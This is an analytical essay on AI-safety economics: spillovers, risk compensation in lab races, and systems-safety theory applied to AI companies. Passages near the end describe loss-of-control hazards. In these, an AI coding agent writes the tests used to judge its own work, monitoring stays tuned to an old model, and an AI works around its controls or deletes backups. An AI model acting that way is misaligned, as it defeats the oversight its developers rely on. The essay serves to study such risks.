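Policy writers have adopted the idea of public goods, mostly to explain why developers do too little about safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the simplest version, in which each actor benefits when others invest in safety but would rather leave the investment to them. Blomquist and colleagues, who discuss the idea most fully, find that people apply it to different things. A 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Venice applied it to safety protocols and ways of verifying them, the Manhattan Declaration of the same year applied it to scientific knowledge about AI, and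 a United Nations advisory body applied it to institutions as well.

Blomquist and colleagues also see drawbacks. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the few developers and states that could do the most may feel less pressure to act. Developing countries may suspect that safety requirements will hold them back. Companies that have to share their safety advances have less reason to pay for them. Some safety research also makes AI more capable, so states will hesitate to give it to their rivals. Testing protocols and incident response plans are fairly easy to separate from capabilities, but technical alignment research is not. Yet alignment research looks most like a best-shot problem, where sharing a single success would help the most.

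*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends starting where the conflict is mildest, with safety advances that give a company hardly any competitive edge and that rivals can share, as Boeing and Airbus share information on aviation safety. This is sensible, but it does more to spread such advances than to fund them, since a company has little commercial reason to produce an advance that gives it no edge. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes that the UN's scientific panel on AI take a guiding role, and calls cooperation "the most rational choice" because no country can manage alone. In the total-effort example, cooperation is best for the three labs together, but each can still gain by contributing less.

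In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) discusses a different public good, society's ability to cope when prevention fails. Its benefits also spread widely, while the costs fall on whoever slows down or keeps emergency capacity on standby. Mengesha proposes a registry where labs, cloud providers and governments would file plans in advance for particular scenarios. Regulators could reward good plans, and participants might post bonds and lose them if they failed to act.

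Mengesha thinks that transparency may substantially improve coordination even without legal commitments. That is plausible for weakest-link problems, where a lab that can see others being careful has a reason to match them. But transparency could backfire under total effort, because a lab that learns its rivals will contribute has a reason to contribute less. Varian finds that the total is never higher, and is sometimes lower, when contributors move one after another than when they all move at once.

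## What happens when safety knowledge spreads to rivals?

Under the rules of total effort, weakest link and best shot, all the labs share one level of safety. But labs with separate levels can still help one another. If a lab publishes a test for deception, or an employee who knows the test moves to a competitor, the competitor's systems may become safer. Economists use the term "spillover" for the part of one developer's knowledge that others can use for free. The 2013 race model has no spillovers.

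### Spending less without becoming less safe

Take three identical labs again. Each unit of effort costs 1, and a lab with effective safety E gets a benefit of 3·ln(1 + E). This time each lab has its own E, which consists of its own effort x plus a share σ of what its two rivals do:

E = x + σ × (the rivals' combined effort).

Nothing spreads if σ is 0, and everything does if σ is 1. A lab keeps adding effort until the marginal benefit, 3/(1 + E), falls to 1. That happens at E = 2, whatever σ is. If all three labs spend the same amount, E is (1 + 2σ)x, so each of them spends

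x = 2/(1 + 2σ).

| σ | Each lab spends | Effective safety | Jointly best spending per lab | Jointly best safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 2 | 2.67 | 8 |

So spending is a poor guide to safety. Someone who saw the labs' safety budgets fall by two thirds would probably conclude that AI had become more dangerous, when the labs had only begun to learn from one another's research. But the spillovers don't benefit anyone outside the labs. Each lab's net benefit rises from 1.3 to 2.6 entirely because its costs fall. The last two columns show a missed opportunity, since each lab reduces its effort when the labs together should do more, now that a unit of effort protects three labs instead of one.

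The exact cancellation depends on several assumptions, including that borrowed knowledge replaces a lab's own work unit for unit. If published tools instead made a lab's own safety work twice as productive, so that E = 2x, the lab would raise its spending from 2 to 2.5 and its safety from 2 to 5.

Another assumption is that every unit of effort costs the same. Suppose instead that x units cost x²/4, so each unit costs more than the last. With no spillovers, a lab still chooses 2 units of effort. At σ = 0.5, it cuts its effort only to 1.5, because each further cut saves less, and its effective safety rises to 3.

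The labs must also be willing to put effort into safety. If one of them is replaced by a reckless lab whose benefit is only 0.5·ln(1 + E), even that lab's first unit of effort isn't worthwhile. At σ = 0.5, the two careful labs each put in 1.33 units of effort, and their effective safety stays at E = 2. The reckless lab still puts in nothing, but its effective safety rises from 0 to 1.33. It keeps all the safety it gains from the others because it has no effort of its own to cut.

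### Who pays for the first discovery?

Spillovers are a bigger problem when a firm has to pay for research before it can use any of it. Suppose a method has a one-time development cost of 12 and reduces expected damage by 0.1 per customer. A single firm with 300 customers would save 30, so it would develop the method. If three firms have 100 customers each, the method saves each firm only 10, and none of them develops it alone. Splitting the cost three ways would solve this, but if the method will leak anyway, each firm would rather let the others pay.

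*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that AI safety research has large spillovers and early fixed costs. Algorithms and other intangible assets spill over more often than physical ones. Much of today's safety research only refines established techniques, but the field is young and leaves plenty of room for exploratory work, which tends to have large spillovers and early costs. The author, Cristian Trout, concludes that we should strongly suspect an undersupply of this exploratory research. Trout infers this from the kind of research it is, and the article has no figures on how much of it the labs do. Evidence from other industries is mixed. One early study found that firms in more concentrated industries invested more in controlling pollution, but later work contradicted it.

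Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks, ideally through a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). The labs would then jointly fund research that they all use. American nuclear operators have a similar arrangement. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they founded an institute that inspects plants, does research and collects best practices, and their mutual insurer sells policies only to the institute's members. Trout concedes that an insurer would not fund speculative new ways of building AI that had no bearing on its customers' existing products, but many experts think that safety will require such a change.

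### A breakthrough that everyone shares

In the spillover example, a lab that receives free safety knowledge can only save money, but in a race it can also use the knowledge to go faster. Going faster for this reason is a form of risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a technology has become safer to use. Risk compensation usually erodes part of the benefit of seatbelts and bicycle helmets, and competition could make the effect worse.

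Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe studied this question in a 2022 working paper on what they call the safety-performance tradeoff. Modeling Cooperation, a research group that built an interactive version of the model with Trager, introduces it with a hypothetical case in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems, though not all, and tell every company and government. The puzzle is why the systems that companies deploy several years later are just as risky as before.

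The model has a curve that gives the highest performance a company can reach at each level of safety. A company that accepts more risk gets a more capable system if it avoids disaster. The breakthrough shifts the curve, so a system with the same performance is now safer. But companies can raise performance instead, and each wants to beat the others.

A small race shows how the whole gain can disappear. Two identical labs choose their performance, p and q. Each wins with a probability equal to its share of the total, and a winner with performance p causes a disaster with probability p/A, where A is the state of safety knowledge. Winning safely is worth 1 and every other outcome 0. The first lab therefore maximises

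p/(p + q) × (1 − p/A).

When the labs are level, raising performance p by 1% increases a lab's chance of winning by a relative 0.5% and reduces its chance of avoiding disaster, if it wins, by a relative p/(A − p)%. These effects balance at p = A/3, where the risk of disaster is one third. If a breakthrough doubles A, both labs double their performance, so the risk stays at one third.

Whether the breakthrough spreads has little effect on the overall risk here. If A rises from 3 to 6 for one lab only, that lab raises its performance from 1 to 1.71, and its rival, trying to keep up, raises its own from 1 to 1.13. The overall risk falls from 33% to 32%. If the first lab shares the breakthrough, the risk returns to 33%.

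### When the breakthrough still helps

Labs can compensate only if they are able to build something more capable. Modeling Cooperation describes a performance boundary, beyond which further performance is prohibitively expensive. In the small race, let the boundary be 1.5:

| Safety knowledge A | Performance, no boundary | Risk | Performance, boundary at 1.5 | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 1 | 33% |
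| 4.5 | 1.5 | 33% | 1.5 | 33% |
| 6 | 2 | 33% | 1.5 | 25% |
| 12 | 4 | 33% | 1.5 | 12.5% |

The first improvement achieves nothing, because the labs use all of it to reach the boundary. After that, every improvement lowers the risk.

Modeling Cooperation draws from this the odd conclusion that safety research may help most when companies don't care about safety, because they are already at the boundary and have no caution left to relax. If companies are holding back out of caution, a small improvement may lead them to hold back less, and only the largest improvements are sure to help. The model leaves out the possibility that a safety discovery might also lead to new technologies that push the boundary outwards. Some risk compensation would then return, though probably less than when companies are far from the boundary.

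The effect of a breakthrough also depends on which systems it covers. In the small race, A protects systems of every capability. Suppose instead that the breakthrough halves the risk for systems with performance up to 1 but does nothing for more capable ones. Both labs then stay at 1, because they would lose the protection if they went further, and the risk falls from 33% to 17%. The method's failure to scale, which would usually be a drawback, keeps the labs from racing ahead in this case.

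In the tradeoff model, a shared breakthrough can make the world more dangerous than if nobody had discovered it, but only if the improvement extends to all levels of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. Modeling Cooperation calls both assumptions quite restrictive and the result "highly unlikely to apply in practice".

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe about races between states, reaches the stronger conclusion that when competitors are not deploying the riskiest technologies, risk compensation will weaken or reverse the effect of making those technologies safer. This fits the logic of the boundary, since states that are holding back from a dangerous technology have plenty of room to use it more.

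The same paper bears on whether a leader should help a laggard catch up. If the two are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard will not use a risky technology unless it catches up, so helping it could put one more risky system into use. If they are bitter enemies and the laggard is close behind, it will cut corners to gamble for an advantage, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. A leader would therefore need to know how hostile its rival is before deciding what to share.

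In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, labs race faster when safety knowledge grows more quickly, but this cancels only part of the safety gain. Li Gan varies how much safety knowledge a month of research produces, and we can treat a higher yield as the result of labs sharing their safety findings. With a quarter more knowledge per month, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if the three labs kept their pace. Instead they raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, and the risk falls only to 66%. Across the higher yields Gan tries, the faster race cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain.

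Less productive safety research also makes the labs in Gan's model race harder. When it yields three quarters as much as it originally did, they put 95% of their computing power into capability research, the most the model allows, and the risk of catastrophe is 89%. They race because they would learn too little from waiting a month to justify the delay. So even within one model, better safety knowledge can make labs race more or less, depending on how productive their safety research was to begin with.

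### Sharing capability findings

Gan also asks what would happen if the labs published the findings they are racing over. In the model, publishing slows the labs to the pace they would choose together, although one would ordinarily expect it to speed AI up.

As noted earlier, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. Impatience accounts for 0.25 of those points, disregard for the danger to other labs for 0.5, and competition for the prize for the remaining 7.5. If every lab immediately publishes all its capability findings, they all work from the same frontier and none can get ahead, so the 7.5 points due to competition disappear.

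The 0.5 points also disappear when the labs share a frontier. With separate frontiers, a lab that does more research gets the full benefit of its own earlier arrival but counts only a third of the danger it adds. On the shared frontier, one lab's extra research is a third of the total input, so it brings arrival forward by a third as much and adds a third as much danger. The lab's own stake is exposed to all of that danger. Because the benefit and the danger shrink by the same proportion, the lab weighs them as the whole group would.

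Only the 0.25 points of impatience remain. This is the same standard as under a common rule, so the labs take the same 69 months and run the same 6% risk. Ending the contest while the labs kept separate frontiers would leave the risk at 12%.

Gan calls this a benchmark and says real publication would fall short of it because labs publish late and keep some research private, and because foreign rivals read what they publish. Even a short delay brings back part of the contest. With Gan's figures, a lab three months ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 39% chance of the prize, compared with 33% if it had no lead, and a year's lead gives it 55%. Private research restores the motive to race in the same way. Foreign rivals could use the findings without joining the shared frontier, and Gan leaves these rivals out of the calculation.

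Another problem with taking the result as advice is that Gan's model includes only catastrophes from misaligned AI and leaves out the danger of people misusing what the labs publish. A government worried about home-made weapons would be unlikely to want every capability finding released at once, even if this removed the reason to race.

### What exactly spreads?

All these models treat knowledge as an amount. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, criticises this practice when discussing a model by Stafford and Trager in which developers share some quantity of information about a technology. Rosenstock argues that knowledge consists of evidence and a framework for drawing conclusions from it, and is "not a commodity to be straightforwardly 'shared'". Recipients learn different things depending on which parts of the evidence they receive. Rosenstock would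 replace the single quantity with a set of choices about what to share and how.

The objection applies directly to σ. A paper describing a test for deception might be enough for a rival whose models resemble the publisher's, but useless to one whose models work differently. Modeling the spillover would then require a separate σ for each method and each pair of labs. Spending would still be a poor measure of safety, and if anything a worse one, because the value of what a lab borrows would depend on which lab it borrows from.

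Labs also choose which of their safety findings to release. Rosenstock points out that a company can advertise its product's good results on one measure and omit poor results on related ones without writing anything false. If labs report on their safety methods this way, a rival may think a method works better than it does. The rival would then take more risk than the method justifies, and the risk of disaster could rise even where accurate knowledge would have left it unchanged.

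### How far safety methods have spread

Learning from human feedback is an example of a method that has spread widely among AI firms. People compare a model's answers, and training then makes the kind they prefer more likely. Paul Christiano and colleagues published an influential version in 2017. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, AI firms have since refined it extensively, and it and its descendants remain central to frontier systems. One descendant is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles.

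But human feedback also improved products, and *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) observed that recommender, advertising, search and translation systems already used it for this purpose. The paper added that making a model more truthful can predictably make it more capable too. It recommended that safety researchers report a method's effect on capabilities alongside its effect on safety, and that they aim to improve safety by more than it would have improved anyway.

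Companies have much less reason to copy a safeguard that wins no customers, even if a rival publishes it freely. The spread of human feedback is therefore a poor basis for estimating σ for the precautions that race models are about.

Safety tests have also begun to spread between labs. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI evaluated each other's models and published their findings separately. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* lists what they looked for, including flattery of users, self-preservation, help with misuse and abilities that could undermine safety testing. Anthropic said it wanted to help the field mature and establish best practices. A shared test helps a lab find a fault, but the lab still has to spend its own resources to fix it.

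Cooperation went further in September 2026, when OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind to address safety problems (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). The companies had been in contact for weeks, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI、Anthropic、谷歌Deepmind展开合作，共同研究AI安全措施* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, compared the contacts to safety cooperation in aviation and said the companies did not need an antitrust exemption.

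The three companies had also been discussing an industry standards body, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The Information's later report, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, described a plan to launch it without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Such a body could increase σ among its members. These reports cover talks and plans, but don't show how much useful knowledge the companies have shared.

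Publishing a method also doesn't oblige anyone to use it. *technical ai safety research plausibly increases p doom* (the probability of catastrophe), a forum post, argues that financial incentives may lead reckless labs to reject even convincing safety research, while cautious labs resist the same incentives because of their leaders' values. If so, this weakens the tradeoff model's most hopeful conclusion, because the labs at the performance boundary, where better safety methods would lower the risk most reliably, may be the least likely to adopt them. Those labs could still adopt methods they can apply without giving anything up, but someone would have to mandate or subsidize the others.

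## Is safety something a developer can buy, or a property of a whole system?

A lab that borrows a safety method from a rival still has to adapt it to its own products, procedures and staff. Race models usually leave this step out. In most of them, more safety effort means less risk, however the developer arranges its safeguards. Many engineers who study accidents in aircraft, chemical plants and power stations reject this assumption. They argue that accidents often arise from interactions among parts, people and incentives, so you can't tell how safe a system is by counting its safeguards.

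### A landing in Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. An A320 has three main ways to slow down on a runway: spoilers (panels that rise from the wings), thrust reversers (which turn the engines' thrust forwards) and wheel brakes. Reversers that opened in the air could bring an aircraft down, so the software blocks them in flight, as Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, points out. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) lists what each system needed before it would work:

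- The reversers needed compressed shock absorbers on both main landing gears, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each.
- The spoilers needed the same, or wheels turning at more than 72 knots on both sides.
- The wheel brakes needed the wheels on both sides to be turning fast enough.

The control tower had warned of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the pilots added speed, as the flight manual instructed. They came in about 20 knots above the recommended speed for the aircraft's weight, and a passing storm front gave them a strong tailwind. The right landing gear touched the runway 770 metres from its start. The left gear touched nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres, with only 1,275 metres of wet runway left. Between the two touchdowns, the pilot tried the wheel brakes, but they did not work. The spoilers and reversers came on once the left gear was down, and the wheel brakes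 began working about four seconds later. The aircraft ran off the end at 72 knots and hit an embankment. One of the pilots and one passenger died.

The braking systems worked as designed. More reliable sensors would have made no difference, because the left gear had too little weight on it. Extra speed protects an aircraft against windshear, and the condition on the shock absorbers protects it against reversers opening in the air. Each rule is sensible, but combined with a tailwind and a wet runway, they left an aircraft moving at more than 150 knots without any of its three braking systems for nine seconds. A looser rule, such as requiring one compressed shock absorber instead of two, might have started the braking sooner, but it would have given weaker protection in flight.

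### Complexity and coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a general theory of accidents like this after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) explains the two ideas behind it. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if a change in one part spreads fast to the others and leaves little time to step in.

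Operators of a complex but loosely coupled system have time to work out what is going wrong. In a simple but tightly coupled system, trouble spreads quickly but takes a familiar form, so designers can prepare for it. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures can combine in a way that nobody foresaw and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design. He concluded that they are inevitable, and that people should not build such systems where an accident would have extremely serious consequences.

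On this view, adding safety devices doesn't solve the problem, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest of the system. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

Dulac and colleagues accept the point about extra devices but think Perrow gave up too early, because he considered hardly any other way to make a system safer. Engineers can replace a dangerous material, simplify a design or loosen its coupling. Connectors that fit only the right socket, for example, prevent wiring mistakes without adding anything that could fail. However, loosening the coupling often reduces performance somewhat, because designers tend to choose tight coupling for its efficiency.

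### Drift towards the boundary

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen (1997) describes how work in an organisation changes after its designers have finished. He pictures work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. A company that crosses the first goes bankrupt, one that crosses the second overloads its staff, and one that crosses the third risks an accident. People constantly vary how they do their jobs. Managers push them towards cheaper ways of working, and they look for easier ones themselves. Both pressures tend to move them towards the accident boundary, and small adjustments can add up to crossing it without anyone deciding to.

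Layers of defence hide this movement. If one layer lapses, the others still hold, so nobody learns that the safety margin has shrunk. Whether one person's shortcut is safe then depends on the shortcuts other people take. Rasmussen traces the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge in 1987 to separate decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and the crew's working patterns. People in different parts of the business were each trying to save time or money, and none of them could see how all these decisions fit together.

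Suppose an AI lab has four independent checks, each of which catches 90% of dangerous errors. One error in 10,000 gets past all four. If one team lets its check slip to 60%, four errors in 10,000 get through, which hardly anyone would notice. If all four checks slip to 60%, 256 in 10,000 get through, even though the lab might still be spending as much on safety as before.

Safety campaigns counter drift, but Rasmussen thinks they work only while they continue. A wider safety margin may not last either, because people adapt to it. If the design that widens the margin also makes the loss of control more sudden, it can leave everyone less safe. Rasmussen would rather show people where the boundary is and let them learn to cope near it.

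*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a simulation that reproduces drift. A race model could include drift too, but the risk would then depend on how long a developer had been under pressure as well as on its current safety effort.

### Safety as control

Leveson, like Rasmussen, treats safety as a matter of control. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson begins with the limits that a system must stay within, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor. A controller, which may be a person or a piece of software, keeps the system within them through a loop:

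1. The controller has a model of the process, meaning beliefs or stored values about its present state.
2. It uses this model to choose an action.
3. The action changes the process.
4. Sensors or reports send back information, which updates the model.

If the model is wrong, an accident can happen even when nothing has broken. In Warsaw, the signals the software relied on still indicated flight for nine seconds after the right wheels touched down.

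Managers and regulators are controllers as well, and their models can be wrong for years. In 2014 a reactor exploded during a restart at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands. Everyone there believed that the ethylbenzene used to warm the reactor could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but nobody had repeated them after the catalyst's composition changed. The chemicals did react, and gave off gas. Meanwhile, liquid rose too high in a connected vessel. A protection system closed the outlet to keep the liquid out of the flare, where the plant burned off waste gas. This trapped the gas, and the pressure rose too fast for the relief valves to prevent the explosion. Leveson notes that the protection devices had all worked as designed.

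Leveson therefore defines risk by how well the controls can keep a system within its limits, instead of by the probability and severity of failures. This definition doesn't fit easily with a formula in which each unit of effort removes a set amount of risk. An experienced team at a fertiliser plant used HAZOP, an older method of looking for hazards, and recommended 436 actions, but missed a problem with a gas supply valve that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. Leveson, who helped create a competing method called STPA, cites the case as evidence for it, and one plant isn't enough to show which method is better. But the case illustrates that the amount of safety work may be a poor measure of the danger that remains.

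### When another safeguard adds risk

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US government to post more guards at nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that more guards may make facilities less secure. Each new guard is another person who might secretly help attackers. Guards may also take less care if they expect others to be watching, and managers may take greater risks because they feel protected.

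The first of these effects alone can eventually make risk rise as safety effort increases. Suppose there is a 2% chance of an outside attack each year. Each team of guards has an independent 50% chance of stopping it, but also adds a 0.1% chance of an inside job.

| Teams of guards | Successful outside attack | Inside job | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
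| 4 | 0.13% | 0.4% | 0.53% |
| 6 | 0.03% | 0.6% | 0.63% |
| 8 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.81% |

The risk is lowest with four teams. A government that went from four to eight would pay twice as much and raise the risk by about half.

An extra safeguard may also do much less good than it seems to, because safeguards can fail for a shared reason. Dulac and colleagues describe an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the sealing rings off all three new oil plugs. Two filters on an AI company's model could fail in the same way. If each misses 10% of dangerous requests and the misses are independent, together they miss 1%. But if a shared blind spot accounts for 8 of those 10 percentage points, together they still miss about 8%.

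A company that believed in the 1% might then release a model it would otherwise have held back. Similarly, according to Dulac and colleagues, the people who approved the Challenger space shuttle's launch in cold weather in 1986 relied partly on a second O-ring to hold if the first one failed. The first ring's failure led the second to fail too, and the shuttle exploded.

These cases contradict the assumption that more safety effort always lowers risk. But if everyone knows the point at which additional safeguards start to raise risk, a race model changes little, because no team would choose safeguards that both slow it down and add danger. The turning point matters when developers or regulators believe that risk keeps falling beyond it. It is also hard to locate because it depends on how a particular developer's safeguards fit together, so two labs with the same budget and the same list of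 safeguards could face different risks.

### One model, two settings

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply these lessons to AI. One of their cases is a subsystem of Boeing's 737 MAX. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker was enough evidence to use it in the new airliner. But the airliner's version differed in important ways that Boeing had not explained to pilots, and fatal crashes followed.

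An AI model is also one component of a larger system. Suppose a coding model issues a destructive command in one task out of 10,000. At one company, it does 100 tasks a day, and an engineer reads every command and catches 99% of the destructive ones. One should get past the engineer about every 27 years, and the company has backups. At another company, the same model does 5,000 tasks a day unsupervised and has permission to delete the backups, and a destructive command runs every two days on average. A test of the model alone would give the same result for both companies.

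Older industries account for how and where a system is used by making a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which discusses safety cases for advanced AI, uses a definition that requires the system to be safe "for a given application in a given operating environment".

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that a model's own safeguards cannot prevent most misuse, because whether a request is harmful depends on its context. Their main example is phishing, in which an email tricks someone into opening a malicious link or attachment. The text can be identical to that of an honest email about a deadline, and the attacker need not show the model the harmful content behind the link. The only way to guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email is to make it refuse to write emails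 at all. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences elsewhere, for example in email scanners and lists of malicious sites. A company that hosts a model can also review an account's whole history, which provides much more information than a single request.

If they are right, a developer's risk depends partly on the work of email providers and others who appear in none of the race models. But they are mainly concerned with misuse and say that the argument applies less strongly to accidents. They also accept that some output, such as sexual images of children, is harmful in every setting, so training a model to refuse it makes sense. Cullen O'Keefe's position in a reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), is closer to theirs than the titles suggest. O'Keefe argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements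 do not help anyone choose between them.

### Looking for hazards inside an AI company

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology explained what Leveson's lessons imply for AI. Those lessons include that reliable components are not enough for safety and that probabilistic methods do not guarantee it. Dobbe later took the same approach in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report, a large expert review.

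Other researchers have begun to use Leveson's method, STPA, on AI. An analyst first lists the losses to avoid and draws a diagram of who or what controls what, then asks how each control action could be unsafe, for instance by coming too late, and what could cause that. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to one scenario and suggested that AI companies need a more systematic approach than their current one. AI agents seem to have many of the interactions that worried Perrow. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a tool's output often goes straight into the text an agent works from, where it can influence all the agent's later reasoning.

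Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used STPA and two related methods to study a generic AI company whose staff write software with the help of an AI agent. They found several ways for the company to lose control of its code even though no safeguard fails:

- Someone correctly orders a shutdown of the agent, but only after a warning has waited in a queue or a decision has gone through a slow approval procedure.
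- Staff relax the permissions, the monitoring and the code review a little at a time. They do so under the same pressures, so the safeguards all weaken together, as in the example of the four checks.
- The company switches to a new model overnight, while its monitoring remains tuned to the old one.
- The agent writes more and more of the tests and documents that reviewers use to judge its later work.

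Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and could not confirm that any of this happens in practice. They also declined to estimate how likely each hazard was, because they see no established way to break a loss of control into steps and give each a probability, there are no past catastrophes to count, and tests of how models are inclined to behave are still immature. A modeller who writes a risk function has to supply numbers that Carlucci and colleagues thought nobody could responsibly give.

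Hazard analysis can add hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to software that uses a language model to help with STPA. The dangers it identifies include an unlogged request to the model and a report emailed before its errors are resolved.

These methods may be less useful against an AI that deliberately works around its controls, which is the catastrophe many people have in mind when they discuss AI races. Carlucci and colleagues point out that their method for finding gradual drift assumes that people and systems are doing their best. A capable AI that was trying to escape would be dangerous in many settings, so here safety looks more like a property of the model. The setting would still affect what the AI could reach and how soon anyone noticed.

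### Organisations that stay safe

The main opposition to Perrow's pessimism comes from research on high-reliability organisations, which do hazardous work for long periods with few disasters. The best-known examples are aircraft carriers and US air traffic control. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing, and at least three people share control over how the gear that stops the aircraft is set. These organisations rehearse emergencies and use simulations so that they don't have to learn everything from accidents. Kroll and colleagues add that such organisations can sometimes stay safe with unreliable equipment, because they value maintenance and treat small irregularities as warnings.

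Dulac and colleagues reply that the researchers chose easy cases. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit the contact between them and keep aircraft well apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake before it does harm. This is loose coupling, and its success fits Perrow's theory. In peacetime, an aircraft carrier can also cancel flights in bad weather without major consequences, while a lab in a close race has much less room to delay work.

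Even so, an AI company could copy the power to call off a landing. Carlucci and colleagues found that the safety frameworks AI companies publish name someone who can expand a model's use before an audit, but no counterpart who can restrict it.

Aviation's record is encouraging. Fatal airline crashes are very rare for the number of flights, although aircraft have become far more complex. Nuclear power is a harder case, because severe accidents have been few but include Chernobyl and Fukushima. The US Navy has a strong record with submarines under SUBSAFE, its programme for checking that hulls are sound. Kroll and colleagues name only one loss since the programme began, the USS *Scorpion*, which had returned to service after the Navy cut safety-critical work from its overhaul to save time. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes Sagan's verdict on American nuclear forces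 in the Cold War, which was that they did worse than people had known but better than anyone should reasonably have expected.

So sustained effort can make a complex system much safer, even if particular safeguards backfire. A risk function that falls as safety effort increases may fairly describe a whole industry over several decades. But aviation improved partly because investigators could study one crash after another. AI developers can learn from small accidents in the same way, but not from a series of the catastrophes that race models describe.

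### What a budget can't buy

A defender of race models can also reply that good organisation takes money and time. Independent reviewers need salaries, hazard analysis takes up engineers' time, and a more loosely coupled system may be slower. All of this can count as safety effort, and a developer that makes no effort will have none of it. This is a good reply, and it preserves the trade-off between safety and speed, but it doesn't show that a given amount of spending lowers the risk by a predictable amount.

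Kroll and colleagues describe a test by Silicon Valley Bank's risk department that showed rising interest rates could badly hurt the bank. The department then changed the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank had to sell bonds at a loss, which set off a run, and it collapsed. The bank had paid for an accurate warning but got no benefit from it. Kroll and colleagues argue that a company cannot install a safety culture like a piece of equipment. Its internal critics need independence, access to information and real influence over decisions.

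Suppose that the risk of disaster is 10% without any safety review, that a review team finds 80% of the dangers, and that managers act on a share *a* of what it finds. The risk is then

10% × (1 − 0.8*a*).

If managers act on everything the team finds, the risk is 2%. If they act on only a quarter of the findings, it is 8%. Doubling the team so that it finds 96% of the dangers would lower that 8% only to 7.6%. Acting on half of the original team's findings would lower it to 6%.

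Competition can reduce *a* without changing the budget, because acting on a finding often means a delay. A race model that measured safety effort by spending would not capture this reduction, but the 2013 model's *s* would, because it is the chance of avoiding disaster.

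## Does more alignment research reliably lower the risk?

Safety spending can lower the risk very little if a company's safety staff never find a solution, even if the company acts on everything they do find. Nobody knows how much research it will take to align powerful AI. Jones's exponential formula leaves out this uncertainty, since each further unit of spending removes a known fraction of the remaining removable danger.

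### A problem of unknown difficulty

Owen Cotton-Barratt, in a series of posts for the Future of Humanity Institute, asks what to expect from work on a problem when we can't guess even the order of magnitude of the effort it needs. Examples include fusion power and writing down a concrete description of human values. Cotton-Barratt assumes that work on such a problem achieves nothing until the total reaches the problem's difficulty, D, at which point the problem is completely solved. Because we don't know D, the benefit we expect is an average over its possible values, which rises smoothly with total work even though the actual benefit comes all at once.

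Suppose alignment could take anything from x to y person-years of research, and every order of magnitude in between is equally likely. On a logarithmic scale, this range has a width of ln(y/x). Once researchers have done z person-years of work, they have covered ln(z/x) of that width, so

chance of success = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

Each doubling of z adds ln 2 / ln(y/x) to the chance, so the tenth doubling adds as much as the first but takes 512 times as much work.

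If the range runs from 100 to 1,000,000 person-years, for example, each doubling adds 7.5 percentage points and each tenfold increase adds 25. The last column below shows an exponential curve that has the same value at 10,000 person-years.

| Total effort (person-years) | Chance of no solution, every order of magnitude equally likely | Chance of no solution, exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% | 93% |
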